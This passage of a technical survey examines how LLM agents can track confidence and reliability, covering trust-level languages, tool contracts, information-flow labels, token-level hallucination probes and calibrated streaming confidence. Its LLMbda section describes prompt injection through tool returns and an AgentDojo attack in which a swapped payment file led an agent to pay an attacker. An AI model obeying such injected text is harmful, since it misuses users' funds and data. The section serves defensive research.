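A function without side effects gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. Suppose one currency converter has last year's exchange rate written into its code, and another fetches today's rate from a bank. Under the rule, the first gets "know" because it has no side effects and the second gets "speculate" because it uses the network, so the converter that is more likely to be wrong gets the higher trust level.

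The rule can also be far too strict. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard way to check whether a number is prime, makes random choices, so the rule would give it "doubt" and a cap of 0.50. But after 40 rounds, the chance that the test accepts a composite number is at most $4^{-40}$.

The rules have other odd results. AXON treats storage as a separate effect, and the first rule doesn't exclude it, so read literally, that rule gives "know" to a function that only loads a saved price from storage, however old the price is. If the rules apply in the listed order, giving network access to a function that uses randomness raises its level from "doubt" to "speculate".

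The same confusion affects the settings for the model itself. When a developer puts part of a program in a `know` block, the compiler sets the temperature to 0.1 and adds rules, such as requiring citations. For a `speculate` block, it sets the temperature to 0.9 and adds no rules. The compiler runs before the model writes anything, so it can't detect a false statement, although AXON's documentation says the `know` block makes hallucination "a compile-time constraint violation". A low temperature makes the model's answers more repeatable, including wrong ones, such as an incorrect price it has memorized. The citation rule is more useful, though the model can still cite an outdated page.

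No published work seems to measure whether these levels improve accuracy or calibration. The documentation for version 0.15.0 reports 1,513 passing software tests, which check that the program follows its own rules. By version 2.81.0, the introduction to AXON focused on legal compliance instead. For example, AXON will not compile a service that sends out regulated health data without a protective filter. The trust levels are best seen as a clear design for recording developers' assumptions about tools.

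### Contracts and blame

Another part of AXON does check the tool's result. A developer can give a tool a *contract*, an idea from programming-language research. The contract's *precondition* describes what the caller must send, and its *postcondition* describes what the tool must return. The runtime blames the caller if the precondition fails, and the tool, which the documentation calls the server, if the postcondition fails. In the documentation's payment example, the precondition requires a positive amount in dollars or euros, and the postcondition requires a transaction number in the result.

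Suppose the price search has a contract that requires a known currency in the request and a positive price in the result:

| What happens | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for a price in "Euro" instead of "EUR" | Caller to blame |
| The search returns −119.00 | Tool to blame |
| The search returns last year's price, 119.00 | No violation |
| The agent asks for euros, and the search returns a price in dollars | No violation |

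Contracts help a developer find the first two kinds of error quickly. The outdated price passes because it is a positive number. The price in dollars passes because the postcondition receives only the output and so can't compare it with the request. It also can't check that a calculator's result equals the price times the exchange rate, because it doesn't see those inputs. Dip and colleagues' check on filtered counts doesn't fit this form either, because it compares the results of several queries. Postconditions that could also see the input and make further calls would catch considerably more errors.

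Blame can also fall on the wrong party, because it shows where a condition first failed, which may not be where the error arose. If the search has no postcondition and returns −119.00, the agent may pass this number to a converter that accepts only positive amounts. The converter's precondition then fails and the runtime blames the caller, although the error came from the search.

### Labels that limit influence

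Security researchers have studied labels on data since the 1970s, and their labels can carry much stronger guarantees. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) use LLMbda, a small formal programming language, to apply this work to agents. They designed it to defend against prompt injection, in which text planted in a tool return takes control of the agent. Its label tracking is also relevant to unintentional errors.

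In LLMbda, every value has a label, which in the main examples is a set drawn from the marks U and S. The conversation with the model has a label too. When the program adds a message, the conversation gets the message's marks, and so does everything the model writes from then on. In the price pipeline, once the shop's page is added to the conversation with the mark U, every later answer also has a U.

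This would soon make the marks useless, so a program can *fork* the conversation. It creates a temporary copy, which it can clear of earlier messages. The copy reads the page and returns only the price, and the program then discards the copy. The price keeps its mark, but the main conversation doesn't get that mark until someone adds the price to it.

The language also tracks influence through decisions. Suppose the agent recommends a shop if its price is below 100 and another shop otherwise. The recommendation doesn't contain the price, but an outdated price could still change it. LLMbda therefore keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current point in a program, and adds it to everything the program computes there. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents, could leak a secret through an instruction the program skipped, because CaMeL updated labels only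 for instructions that ran.

Their main theorem is a form of *noninterference*, the property that marked inputs can't influence unmarked outputs. Take two runs of a program that differ only in their marked inputs, for example in the price on the shop's page. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probability distributions of the unmarked results. If both runs are certain to finish, $\mu$ and $\nu$ are identical. Otherwise the difference between them is limited by

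$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \le \frac{d_\mu + d_\nu}{2},$$

where $\Delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, and $d_\mu$ and $d_\nu$ are the probabilities that the runs don't finish. If each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, $\Delta$ is at most 0.02. Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in the proof checker Lean, about the same interpreter that calls the model.

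The theorem requires the model's responses to follow a probability distribution that depends only on the conversation, but they can be false, malformed or hostile. Developers have to label the data sources correctly and check the labels before sensitive actions. The formal description also treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation.

When labels track reliability and someone discovers that the shop's page was out of date, the labels show precisely which of the agent's outputs could have been affected. They can't be used to detect such errors, so a wrong exchange rate from a source the developer considers trusted would have no mark.

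Strict labels also block useful work, such as paying a bill whose amount is in an untrusted file. LLMbda therefore has an instruction called `endorse`, which removes the U from a value. It can't remove an S, and a second theorem shows that endorsement never causes secrets to leak. One fairly safe use is to have the model sort an email into one of $n$ fixed categories and endorse only the category, so that at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information from the email get through, or three bits for eight categories.

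Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each, and they ran every combination three times. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without attacks:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| LLMbda without `endorse` | – | 62.5% | 54.2% |
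| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | – | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | – | 37.5% |

With only 16 tasks, the uncertainty is around 20 percentage points either way, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs with `endorse` available. The labels don't fully explain this low rate, because about two thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the agent's plan would never call anyway.

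Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker replaced the file with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the file's contents, as the task required, and paid. As with the outdated price, the program had permission to use a source that was wrong, but here an attacker had made it wrong. Without endorsement, the labels block the attack, but they also block the legitimate payment.

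### Separate evidence for and against

A single ladder of trust levels can't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. A price that nobody has checked and a price on which two good sources disagree might both be labeled "doubt". *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) uses labels with two parts, one for supporting evidence and one for evidence against. Each part is absent, weak or strong, giving nine possible labels. The unchecked price is labeled (absent, absent) and the disputed one (strong, strong).

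The method is designed for reviewing software that depends on outside components, where the model has to consult documentation and security notices. It breaks a goal into claims, and a language model grades the evidence for and against each one. If a claim's label changes, the program re-examines the claims that depend on it. The program can also return to earlier claims with a more specific question.

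In the worked example, a program receives payment requests, and the question is whether a request can reach the payment step without proper checks. The names and security notices are invented. The model first reads the general documentation for the request parser and records weak support for the parser's safety. It then finds that no later component checks the structure of the data. The program directing the model sends it back to the parser with this specific concern, and the model finds a notice about that kind of flaw. The parser's label becomes (weak, strong), and after further updates the overall goal has strong evidence against it.

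New evidence combines with old by taking the higher grade in each part. This also helps with copied sources, the problem in Jiao and colleagues' LaunderBench, because five weak reports that support a price still amount to weak support. The same applies to five independent reports, unless the model identifies them as independent and gives them a better grade together.

Mitchell and Wang also propose a finer version that records why each piece of evidence deserves trust. It uses another ladder, whose levels from lowest to highest are the model's own judgment, evidence with a source, evidence confirmed to apply to the case, agreement among independent sources, and a check by a person or a deterministic tool. Combining evidence by keeping the best strength and the best basis separately would be a form of semantic laundering. Strong support from the model's memory and weak support that a person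 has checked would become "strong, checked", although no strong evidence was ever checked.

Their solution is to store the strongest evidence at or above each rung. If piece $i$ has strength $g_i$ and basis $k_i$, the label records, for every basis $k$,

$$b(k) = \max\{\, g_i : k_i \text{ is at least as good as } k \,\},$$

with "absent" if there is no such evidence. In the example, $b$ is strong for the lowest rung and weak for the other four. A program that requires checked evidence then correctly sees only weak support.

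The only formal result is a proof that the process stops. If the label on each of $K$ claims can rise at most $H$ times, there can be at most $HK$ rises. The worked example has seven claims and $H = 4$, so the limit is 28, and the trace has 11. The proof assumes that the number of claims is finite, that labels never go down, and that each call to the model finishes. It neither assumes nor shows that the model's grades are right. Mitchell and Wang state that the method can't correct an agent that consistently misjudges evidence, though it makes the errors visible. The final labels may also depend on the order of the checks. Mitchell and Wang haven't yet built or tested the system.

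Labels that never go down would be a problem for prices, because strong support for an old price would remain after the shop changed it. The system could at best add strong evidence against the old price. The price pipeline would need one of the two fixes Mitchell and Wang suggest, either allowing a limited number of corrections or periodically resetting the affected labels.

### What a type can promise

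Types are another kind of label that a compiler can check. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) presents a formal language for agents in which every component has a type. A call to a language model always takes and returns a string. Tools can have other types, but in the agent configurations that Liu studies, they also take and return strings.

Liu proves that an agent with correct types either returns a value of the promised type or stops at a *guard*, an explicit check such as "the price is positive". Liu also proves that an agent loop with a limit of $n$ steps ends after at most $n$ steps. The proofs, which include 42 theorems in the proof checker Coq, assume that every call to a model or tool returns a result, though Liu acknowledges that real services can time out. They also cover only a temperature of 0, at which the model is supposed to give one fixed answer for each input. Liu points out that 72% of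 configurations with an explicit temperature set it to 0.3 or less, but a model at 0.3 still makes random choices.

These guarantees help developers build agents that don't crash, but they do very little to show whether the output is right. An outdated price has the same type as a current one, since both are strings. The rule for loops even allows a new kind of silent error. When an agent reaches its step limit, the formal rule returns whatever text the agent has. This text has the promised type, so type checking can't reveal whether the answer is finished or was interrupted.

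Liu's formal limit on the cost of a run also needs a correction. It multiplies the number of steps by the price of the most expensive call, which gives $0.20 for 20 steps at $0.01 per call. But each step can call both the model and a tool, so the limit should be $0.40. Liu's own test of the theorem counts two calls per step for agents with tools.

The resulting program searches agent configurations for structural mistakes, such as a missing instruction or a loop with no proper way to end. When Liu checked 50 of its error reports by hand, 27 were real. Most of the false alarms occurred because the part reported missing was in separate Python code. Once the program could read that code too, 96% of the remaining reports were real. The program does not test the agents' answers.

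Two extensions that would bring the language closer to confidence tracking are still future work. One is a system of effects, for which Liu gives only a sketch, that would record which components call a model, use a tool or change the memory. The other would give a model call the type $\text{Str} \to \text{Dist}(\text{Str})$, meaning that it returns a probability distribution over strings. Connecting two steps would then require averaging the second step over all possible outputs of the first:

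$$\Pr(z \mid x) = \sum_y \Pr(y \mid x)\,\Pr(z \mid y).$$

With such types, one could calculate how the randomness of each step affects the final answer. The result would still be the probability of producing a certain string, not the probability that the string is correct. Like a token probability, it can be close to 1 even when the string is an outdated price.

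## Estimating the reliability of tokens as they are produced

Reliability estimates for individual tokens can single out a doubtful name or number in an answer, which a trust level assigned to a whole tool can't do. Software can compute many of these estimates while the model is still writing. The ones that need the least computation use probabilities the model already calculates. Others come from trained detectors that use the model's internal activations or its text.

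### Token probability and entropy

For a token $x_t$ that follows the text $x_{<t}$, the two basic signals are the log-probability $\ell_t$ and the entropy $H_t$:

$$\ell_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The log-probability describes only the token the software picked, while entropy describes the whole distribution. Some studies use a token's *perplexity*, $1/p$, which contains the same information as the log-probability.

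Both signals mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. In the earlier "Paris" example, the three possible first tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.49 bits, even though all three led to the same answer. The entropy would be the same if the candidates were "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", but the model would then be unsure of the fact itself.

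*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, separates these cases. One samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. This gives 0 bits for the three ways of saying "Paris" and 1.49 for the three cities. But generating several complete answers takes a lot of computation and is too slow for a stream. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, instead have the model answer in one word, so that the answer's probability depends less on phrasing. They acknowledge that this doesn't suit long answers.

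### Why a false name soon looks certain

A token's probability is conditional on everything before it, including the model's own mistakes. Suppose an agent has no information about who founded a shop and writes "Anders Mikkelsen". The model might give "Anders" a probability of 0.08, "Mikkel" 0.10 and "sen" 0.97. The last value is high because "sen" naturally follows "Mikkel", whether or not the name is right. If the agent repeats the name in the next sentence, all three values will probably be close to 1.

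In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) measured this effect using RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked hallucinations, which are passages that sound plausible but are false or unsupported. They recomputed the token probabilities for four open models: Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The median hallucinated passage had six to eight tokens, depending on the model.

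Entropy and perplexity separated the first token of a hallucinated passage from ordinary tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the passage, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5 on either measure. If a seven-token passage has an AUROC of 0.8 for the first token and 0.52 for the other six, the average is 0.56. A detector that treats all tokens alike would therefore miss most of the available signal.

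These are averages, and the first token was much easier to detect in some responses than in others. The models are also old, but the explanation applies to any model that generates tokens one at a time, so it is sensible to judge a name by its most suspicious token rather than by the average across its tokens.

### What model interfaces return

Developers can compute all these signals for an open-weight model they run themselves. With a commercial model, they depend on what the provider's API returns, which for reasoning models often includes none of these signals.

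OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its main interface, lists an option to include log-probabilities with the output text. Each entry holds a token and its log-probability, along with alternative tokens and their log-probabilities. However, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove this option unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". Two of the models in the guide, including the most capable, don't have a "none" setting.

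Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how to request log-probabilities for the chosen tokens and up to 20 alternatives. But J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why newer models returned no log-probabilities, and was told that the omission is intentional for all 3.X models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). LossFunctionary got a similar reply about the newer Interactions interface, which has no field for log-probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

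| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Open-weight models on the developer's own computers | Yes |

Log probabilities may not work even when a model officially supports them. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer got the probability of the chosen token from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 but a server error when requesting two or more alternatives. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence signal for classification labels got an empty list whenever the output had to follow a schema. This is a problem for agents, because programs often need their output in a fixed format.

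Turning reasoning off to get token probabilities is a poor choice for many agents. Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen models less likely to adopt plausible tool errors. Probabilities for a reasoning model's final answer might not help much anyway, because the useful uncertainty would be in the reasoning tokens. If the model has already chosen a price in its hidden reasoning, it only has to copy that price into the answer, and the digits will have high probabilities.

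### Detecting fabricated entities from activations

A model's activations contain more information than its output probabilities. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads these activations. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag made-up names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them.

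They chose these entities over whole claims because an entity has a clear start and end in the text, so every token in it can take the entity's label. To check claims, existing systems wait for a complete sentence, rewrite it as separate statements and search for evidence on each. The rewritten statements no longer line up with the original tokens.

The researchers obtained the labels in three steps:

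1. They wrote prompts that call for many details, such as questions about specialised topics, famous people and court cases, and requests for citations. Together with an existing set of 2,280 prompts, this gave over 20,000.
2. The models under study answered them at length.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

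The simplest probe is linear. It takes the activations $\mathbf{h}_i$ for token $i$ from a layer near the end of the model and computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. This adds almost no work, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. A stronger version also trains *LoRA adapters*, small additions to the model's own weights.

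An entity's score is the highest score of any token in it. Training also gradually shifts towards this maximum, because often only part of a labelled passage is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. This fits Snel and Oh's finding that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens.

The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact has long factual answers, HealthBench has long medical answers, and TriviaQA has short trivia answers. For the math problems in MATH, the researchers scored the whole solution by its most suspicious token.

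| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Probes have the largest advantage on long answers, where users most need to know which details to doubt. The results on HealthBench and MATH are encouraging because the probes were not trained on either. The TriviaQA results overstate how well every method works, because the researchers kept only questions that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

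LoRA adapters can change what the model writes, whereas a linear probe leaves the model unchanged. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty for departing from the original model's output kept the change very small, and the AUROC was still 0.89.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can still give mostly false alarms when few entities are hallucinated. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the correct entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. If 20 of an answer's 100 entities were hallucinated, the probe would flag about 14 of those and 8 correct ones. If only 5 were hallucinated, it would flag 3 or 4 of those and 9 or 10 correct ones, so most of its warnings would be false alarms. At the same threshold, the share of false alarms rises as the model becomes more accurate.

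### How good the labels are

In Obeso and colleagues' audit of their labels, a human annotator agreed with Claude's label on 84% of 50 entities. The researchers also planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process found 80.6% of these errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

They write that such noise limits how well a probe can perform. A rough calculation suggests a further problem. Let $\pi$ be the share of entities that are really hallucinated, $r$ the share of those that the labels mark as hallucinated, and $f$ the share of correct entities that the labels wrongly mark. If a detector gave the true verdict on every entity, its AUROC against these labels would be

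$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(r-f)}{P(1-P)}\right], \qquad P = \pi r + (1-\pi)f.$$

With $r = 0.806$ and $f = 0.158$, this is at most about 0.82 for any value of $\pi$. The LoRA probe scored 0.90, perhaps because the labels on real answers are better than the planted errors suggest. The probe may also have partly learned to predict Claude's mistakes, for instance by flagging obscure but real people whom a web search can't find. The audit is too small to tell whether either explanation, or both, is right.

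There is also no reason to expect calibrated scores, because the training gives entity tokens ten times the weight of other tokens.

### Abstaining in mid-response

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop a model mid-answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, their system checked the probe's score after every token. As soon as a score exceeded a threshold, the system stopped the model and answered "I don't know" instead.

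Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made it attempt fewer questions and get a larger share of them right, but a threshold low enough to meaningfully reduce hallucinations also lost about half of the correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the model would get at most about 24 right without the probe and about 12 with it at that threshold. Obeso and colleagues call this tradeoff impractical for real use.

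SimpleQA answers are also short enough to replace entirely, unlike a long streamed answer that the customer has already started to read.

### Later probes and partial answers

Several later projects refine this approach. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection of hallucinated entities. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to determine whether neighbouring tokens belong to the same entity and another to evaluate the extracted entity. It adds two more probes to grade the model's subsequent corrections and retractions.

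Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, tested how early a detector can work. It reads activations from a middle layer and estimates whether the model's answer will be correct. One version uses only the question, so it can finish before the model has written anything. Another also uses the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC (here as a percentage) was:

| What the detector reads | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
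|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.3 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Question and answer | 94.0 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

The researchers then gave the second version only the first part of each answer, using MMLU-Pro, a set of professional multiple-choice questions whose answers often include several steps of reasoning. AUROC rose steadily by 4.9 points as that part grew from 5% to 100% of the answer's tokens. Most of what the detector can find is available at the start, and because the rise almost exactly matches the gap between the two rows of the table, the first 5% of an answer seems to add little information beyond the question.

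Bhatnagar and colleagues also report that the system could refuse the questions it was least confident about and answer the rest more accurately. However, their accuracy curve for TriviaQA starts at 85.7% with no refusals, which contradicts their own statistic that the model gets only 56.7% of those questions right. The AUROC results don't depend on this curve.

The detector is meant to recognise when a model lacks knowledge. The researchers state that it can't detect errors caused by false training data or faulty logic, and they did not test it on agents that use tools.

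### Hard questions and missing knowledge

A detector can score well without detecting anything about what the model knows. Seo and colleagues point to two shortcuts. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a detector can learn to flag history questions. It can also learn that yes-or-no questions are safer than open ones, because a yes-or-no guess is right more often.

Suppose half the questions in a test are about science and half about history, and the model gets 80% of the science questions and 20% of the history questions right. A detector that recognises only the subject would have an AUROC of 0.80, which is higher than entropy's in most columns of Obeso and colleagues' table. On a test with only history questions, its AUROC would fall to 0.50.

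Seo and colleagues measure this effect by estimating how well a detector could do from information about the question alone and subtracting that from its overall score. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on shortcuts and therefore generalise poorly. Their criticism applies most directly to detectors that run before the model answers, like the question-only version of DRIFT. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained this version on one dataset and tested it on another, most of its scores stayed between 72 and 88, which counts in its favour, but the datasets could share some shortcuts.

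Entity probes may have a related weakness. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could judge another model's text almost as well as text from its own model, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. They see this as evidence that the probes capture general signs of factuality. It also means that much of the signal doesn't come from the internal uncertainty of the model that wrote the text, since the probed model had no access to it. The signal may come from the probed model's own knowledge, or from the kind of detail that models tend to invent.

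Because of this transfer, a developer whose provider returns neither activations nor probabilities can pass the text through an open model and run the probe there, though this means running a second model.

### A detector that reads only the text

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TokenHD, a separate small model with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that reads a question and its answer and scores every token from 0 to 1. It looks for errors in reasoning, such as a wrong intermediate result in a mathematical solution. The researchers intend it mainly for checking finished text.

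The training labels again came from other models. Four models marked incorrect passages in solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and a program matched each marked passage to the exact original words. The researchers then combined the four sets of marks, giving more weight to models that agreed with a small set of reference labels. The weighted labels scored 78.2 against the reference labels, compared with 60.2 for a plain average.

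These scores are *F1* values, which combine the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. If both shares are 65%, F1 is 65. The second column gives the percentage of tokens in correct solutions that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. All results are for Math-500, a set of mathematical problems.

| Detector | F1 on faulty solutions | Tokens left alone in correct ones |
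|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 49.5 | 99.8% |
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 64.6 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 98.6% |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9% |

The smallest detector finds errors nearly as well as the largest on these problems, and the main benefit of a larger detector is fewer false alarms. The smallest detector also beats GPT-4.1, one of the models that supplied its training labels.

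The reference labels came from GPT-5 and o3, so the scores measure agreement with those two models. Human raters rated the mathematics labels 4.63 out of 5. However, the test leaves out solutions with a wrong final answer in which GPT-5 and o3 marked no error. Those mistakes are the hardest to find, so the scores are probably somewhat too high.

Performance depends heavily on the subject and on which model wrote the answer. The next table gives F1 for the largest detector, first with its original training on mathematics and then with added examples of code and of solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

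| Writer of the answers | Training | Math-500 | Code-Elo | LiveCodeBench-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics only | 64.6 | 49.4 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | With added examples | 64.6 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mathematics only | 41.4 | 22.4 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With added examples | 42.5 | 68.2 | 56.8 |

Training on code largely solves the problem with code. It is less clear why the detector does so poorly on Gemini's mathematics, where adding Gemini's own solutions to the training data raised the score by only about one point. Gemini's errors may be subtler. A developer would need to test the detector again whenever the model changes.

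TokenHD's scores also need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities. Wrong tokens are rare, so the training gives them extra weight. If a share $h$ of all tokens is wrong, wrong tokens get the weight $1-h$ and correct ones $h$. For a token with a true risk $q$, the score that minimises the training loss is then

$$s = \frac{(1-h)\,q}{(1-h)\,q + h\,(1-q)}.$$

With $h = 0.05$, a token with a 5% risk gets a score of 0.5. TokenHD's threshold for flagging a token is also 0.5, so it may flag tokens that are only slightly riskier than average.

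### Errors that start outside the model

Min and colleagues concentrate on reasoning partly because, in their view, search tools can largely prevent factual hallucinations, but this depends on the tools returning correct information. If the agent in the price pipeline correctly copies last year's price from the shop's page, the digits look certain. A probe for invented entities is unlikely to flag the price, since the agent didn't invent it, and Obeso and colleagues exclude errors relative to source material from their method's scope. Under RAGTruth's annotation scheme, the price would count as correct because it agrees with the source.

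Yang and colleagues' classifier used activations to detect corrupted code output, but in that case the model could usually work out the right number itself. It can't work out a shop's current price, and a probe might react more strongly to the correct price of a new product the model has never seen than to an old price it memorized in training.

Token-level detectors are better suited to catching errors that come from the model itself, such as a price the agent makes up when the search returns nothing. The probes were trained to find this kind of error, but none of these studies tested them on such a case.

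## How confidence should move while a response is streaming

A detector that scores every token produces new estimates as the model writes, so software that shows one running confidence for the whole response needs a rule for how that number may change. AXON's developers chose a simple rule in which every stream starts at the lowest trust level, "doubt", and its level can rise but never fall. A calibrated probability can follow this rule only if it never changes, even though starting at "doubt" makes the rule sound cautious.

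### AXON's model of a stream

AXON's developers define a stream as

$$\text{Stream}(\tau) = \nu X.\,(\text{StreamChunk} \times \text{EpistemicState} \times X).$$

A chunk is a piece of text with its position and time. The epistemic state consists of a level, from "doubt" to "know", and a confidence from 0 to 1. $X$ stands for the rest of the stream, which has the same form, and $\nu$ allows it to continue indefinitely. The developers add a condition for any two chunks:

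$$i < j \;\Rightarrow\; \text{level}_i \sqsubseteq \text{level}_j$$

They also apply it to the number, writing that "confidence can only increase monotonically until convergence". The documentation lists this model among four "convergence theorems" but gives no proof. The condition doesn't follow from the definition, because a stream with falling levels also fits it.

In the developers' example, a trading desk receives market data in chunks, each of which starts at "doubt". Once the stream is complete, the program validates the result against a schema and promotes it to "believe". The same step would promote last year's price in the price pipeline. The promotion is also hard to reconcile with AXON's lowest-level rule for chains of tools, because the market feed is declared as "speculate".

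### Why calibrated confidence must be able to fall

Let $c_t$ be the confidence, after $t$ tokens, that the finished response will be right, and let $Y$ be 1 if it is. If $c_t$ is calibrated, its average over all responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c_t)\bigr] = \Pr(Y = 1).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so the average confidence must equal the overall success rate at every point in the stream. If confidence never falls between two points $s < t$, then $c_t - c_s$ is never negative. But its average is zero, so it must be zero for every response (strictly, with probability 1). A calibrated confidence that never falls must therefore stay constant.

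Suppose an agent writes 100 responses, 60 of them right. When each response is half written, 50 look good, and 40 of those will turn out right. The other 50 look bad, and 20 of those will turn out right. At the end, someone checks which responses are right. The table compares calibrated confidence with a number that starts at the same value but can only rise.

| Point in the stream | Responses | Right | Calibrated | Never falls |
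|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Halfway, looks good | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Halfway, looks bad | 50 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Checked, right | 60 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Checked, wrong, had looked good | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Checked, wrong, had looked bad | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

After the check, the confidence score that never falls is still 0.8 for ten responses, all of them wrong. Its average rose from 0.60 to 0.70 to 0.86, although the success rate was 60% throughout.

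Starting lower, as AXON does, doesn't solve this. A confidence score that never falls must start at or below the lowest value that could later be justified. If a check can prove the response wrong, that value is 0, and the score must stay there while the response might still turn out wrong. The score would then be a guaranteed minimum, which is of little use as an estimate.

One could also read AXON's number as the chance that everything so far is right, but that chance can only shrink as the text grows. With three independent facts, each 90% likely to be right, it falls from 0.90 to 0.81 to 0.73. A number for the newest chunk alone could move either way, and there is no general reason for later chunks to be better. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that early errors in an answer make later ones more likely, and that length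 itself adds a smaller, limited decline.

### Martingales

In probability theory, a sequence is a *martingale* if its expected next value, given everything known so far, is its current value:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = c_t$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_t$ is the information available after $t$ tokens. Individual moves can be large, but their expected value given $\mathcal{F}_t$ is zero. If an agent expects its confidence to rise, it should raise that confidence now. By Doob's convergence theorem, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges, so AXON does not need a rising sequence to get convergence.

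For a token stream, the property follows from how the model writes. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that the model reaches a right answer if it continues from the text $x$, and let $xv$ be that text with the token $v$ added. Then

$$q(x) = \sum_v p(v \mid x)\, q(xv).$$

The current chance of success is a weighted average of the chances after each possible next token, so if one token would raise it, another must lower it.

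*PS-PPO* (2026) measures $q$ directly by cutting solutions to the MATH-500 problems at the halfway point and having the model complete each one 32 times. Of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions that were right in the end, 16.9% had a success rate below 0.8 at that point, and 7.1% still did after three quarters of the text. A right answer can therefore look doubtful until quite late. Running 32 extra completions per estimate takes too much compute for most live streams.

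Being a martingale is a stricter requirement than being calibrated at each point. Suppose the 100 responses go through ten checks while they stream, each as informative as the halfway look above, with independent errors. An estimator that uses only the latest check reports 0.8 or 0.4 and is calibrated at all ten points. But if an agent acts on a response the first time it gets a 0.8, only about 61% of the responses it acts on are right, because 94% of all wrong responses pass at least one of the ten checks. A martingale based on all the checks so far gives 0.64 after a bad result followed by a good one, and at least 80% of the responses that ever reach 0.8 are right.

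There is also a limit on how much a martingale may move. Its average squared movement equals the drop in the average of $c(1-c)$, a measure of remaining uncertainty:

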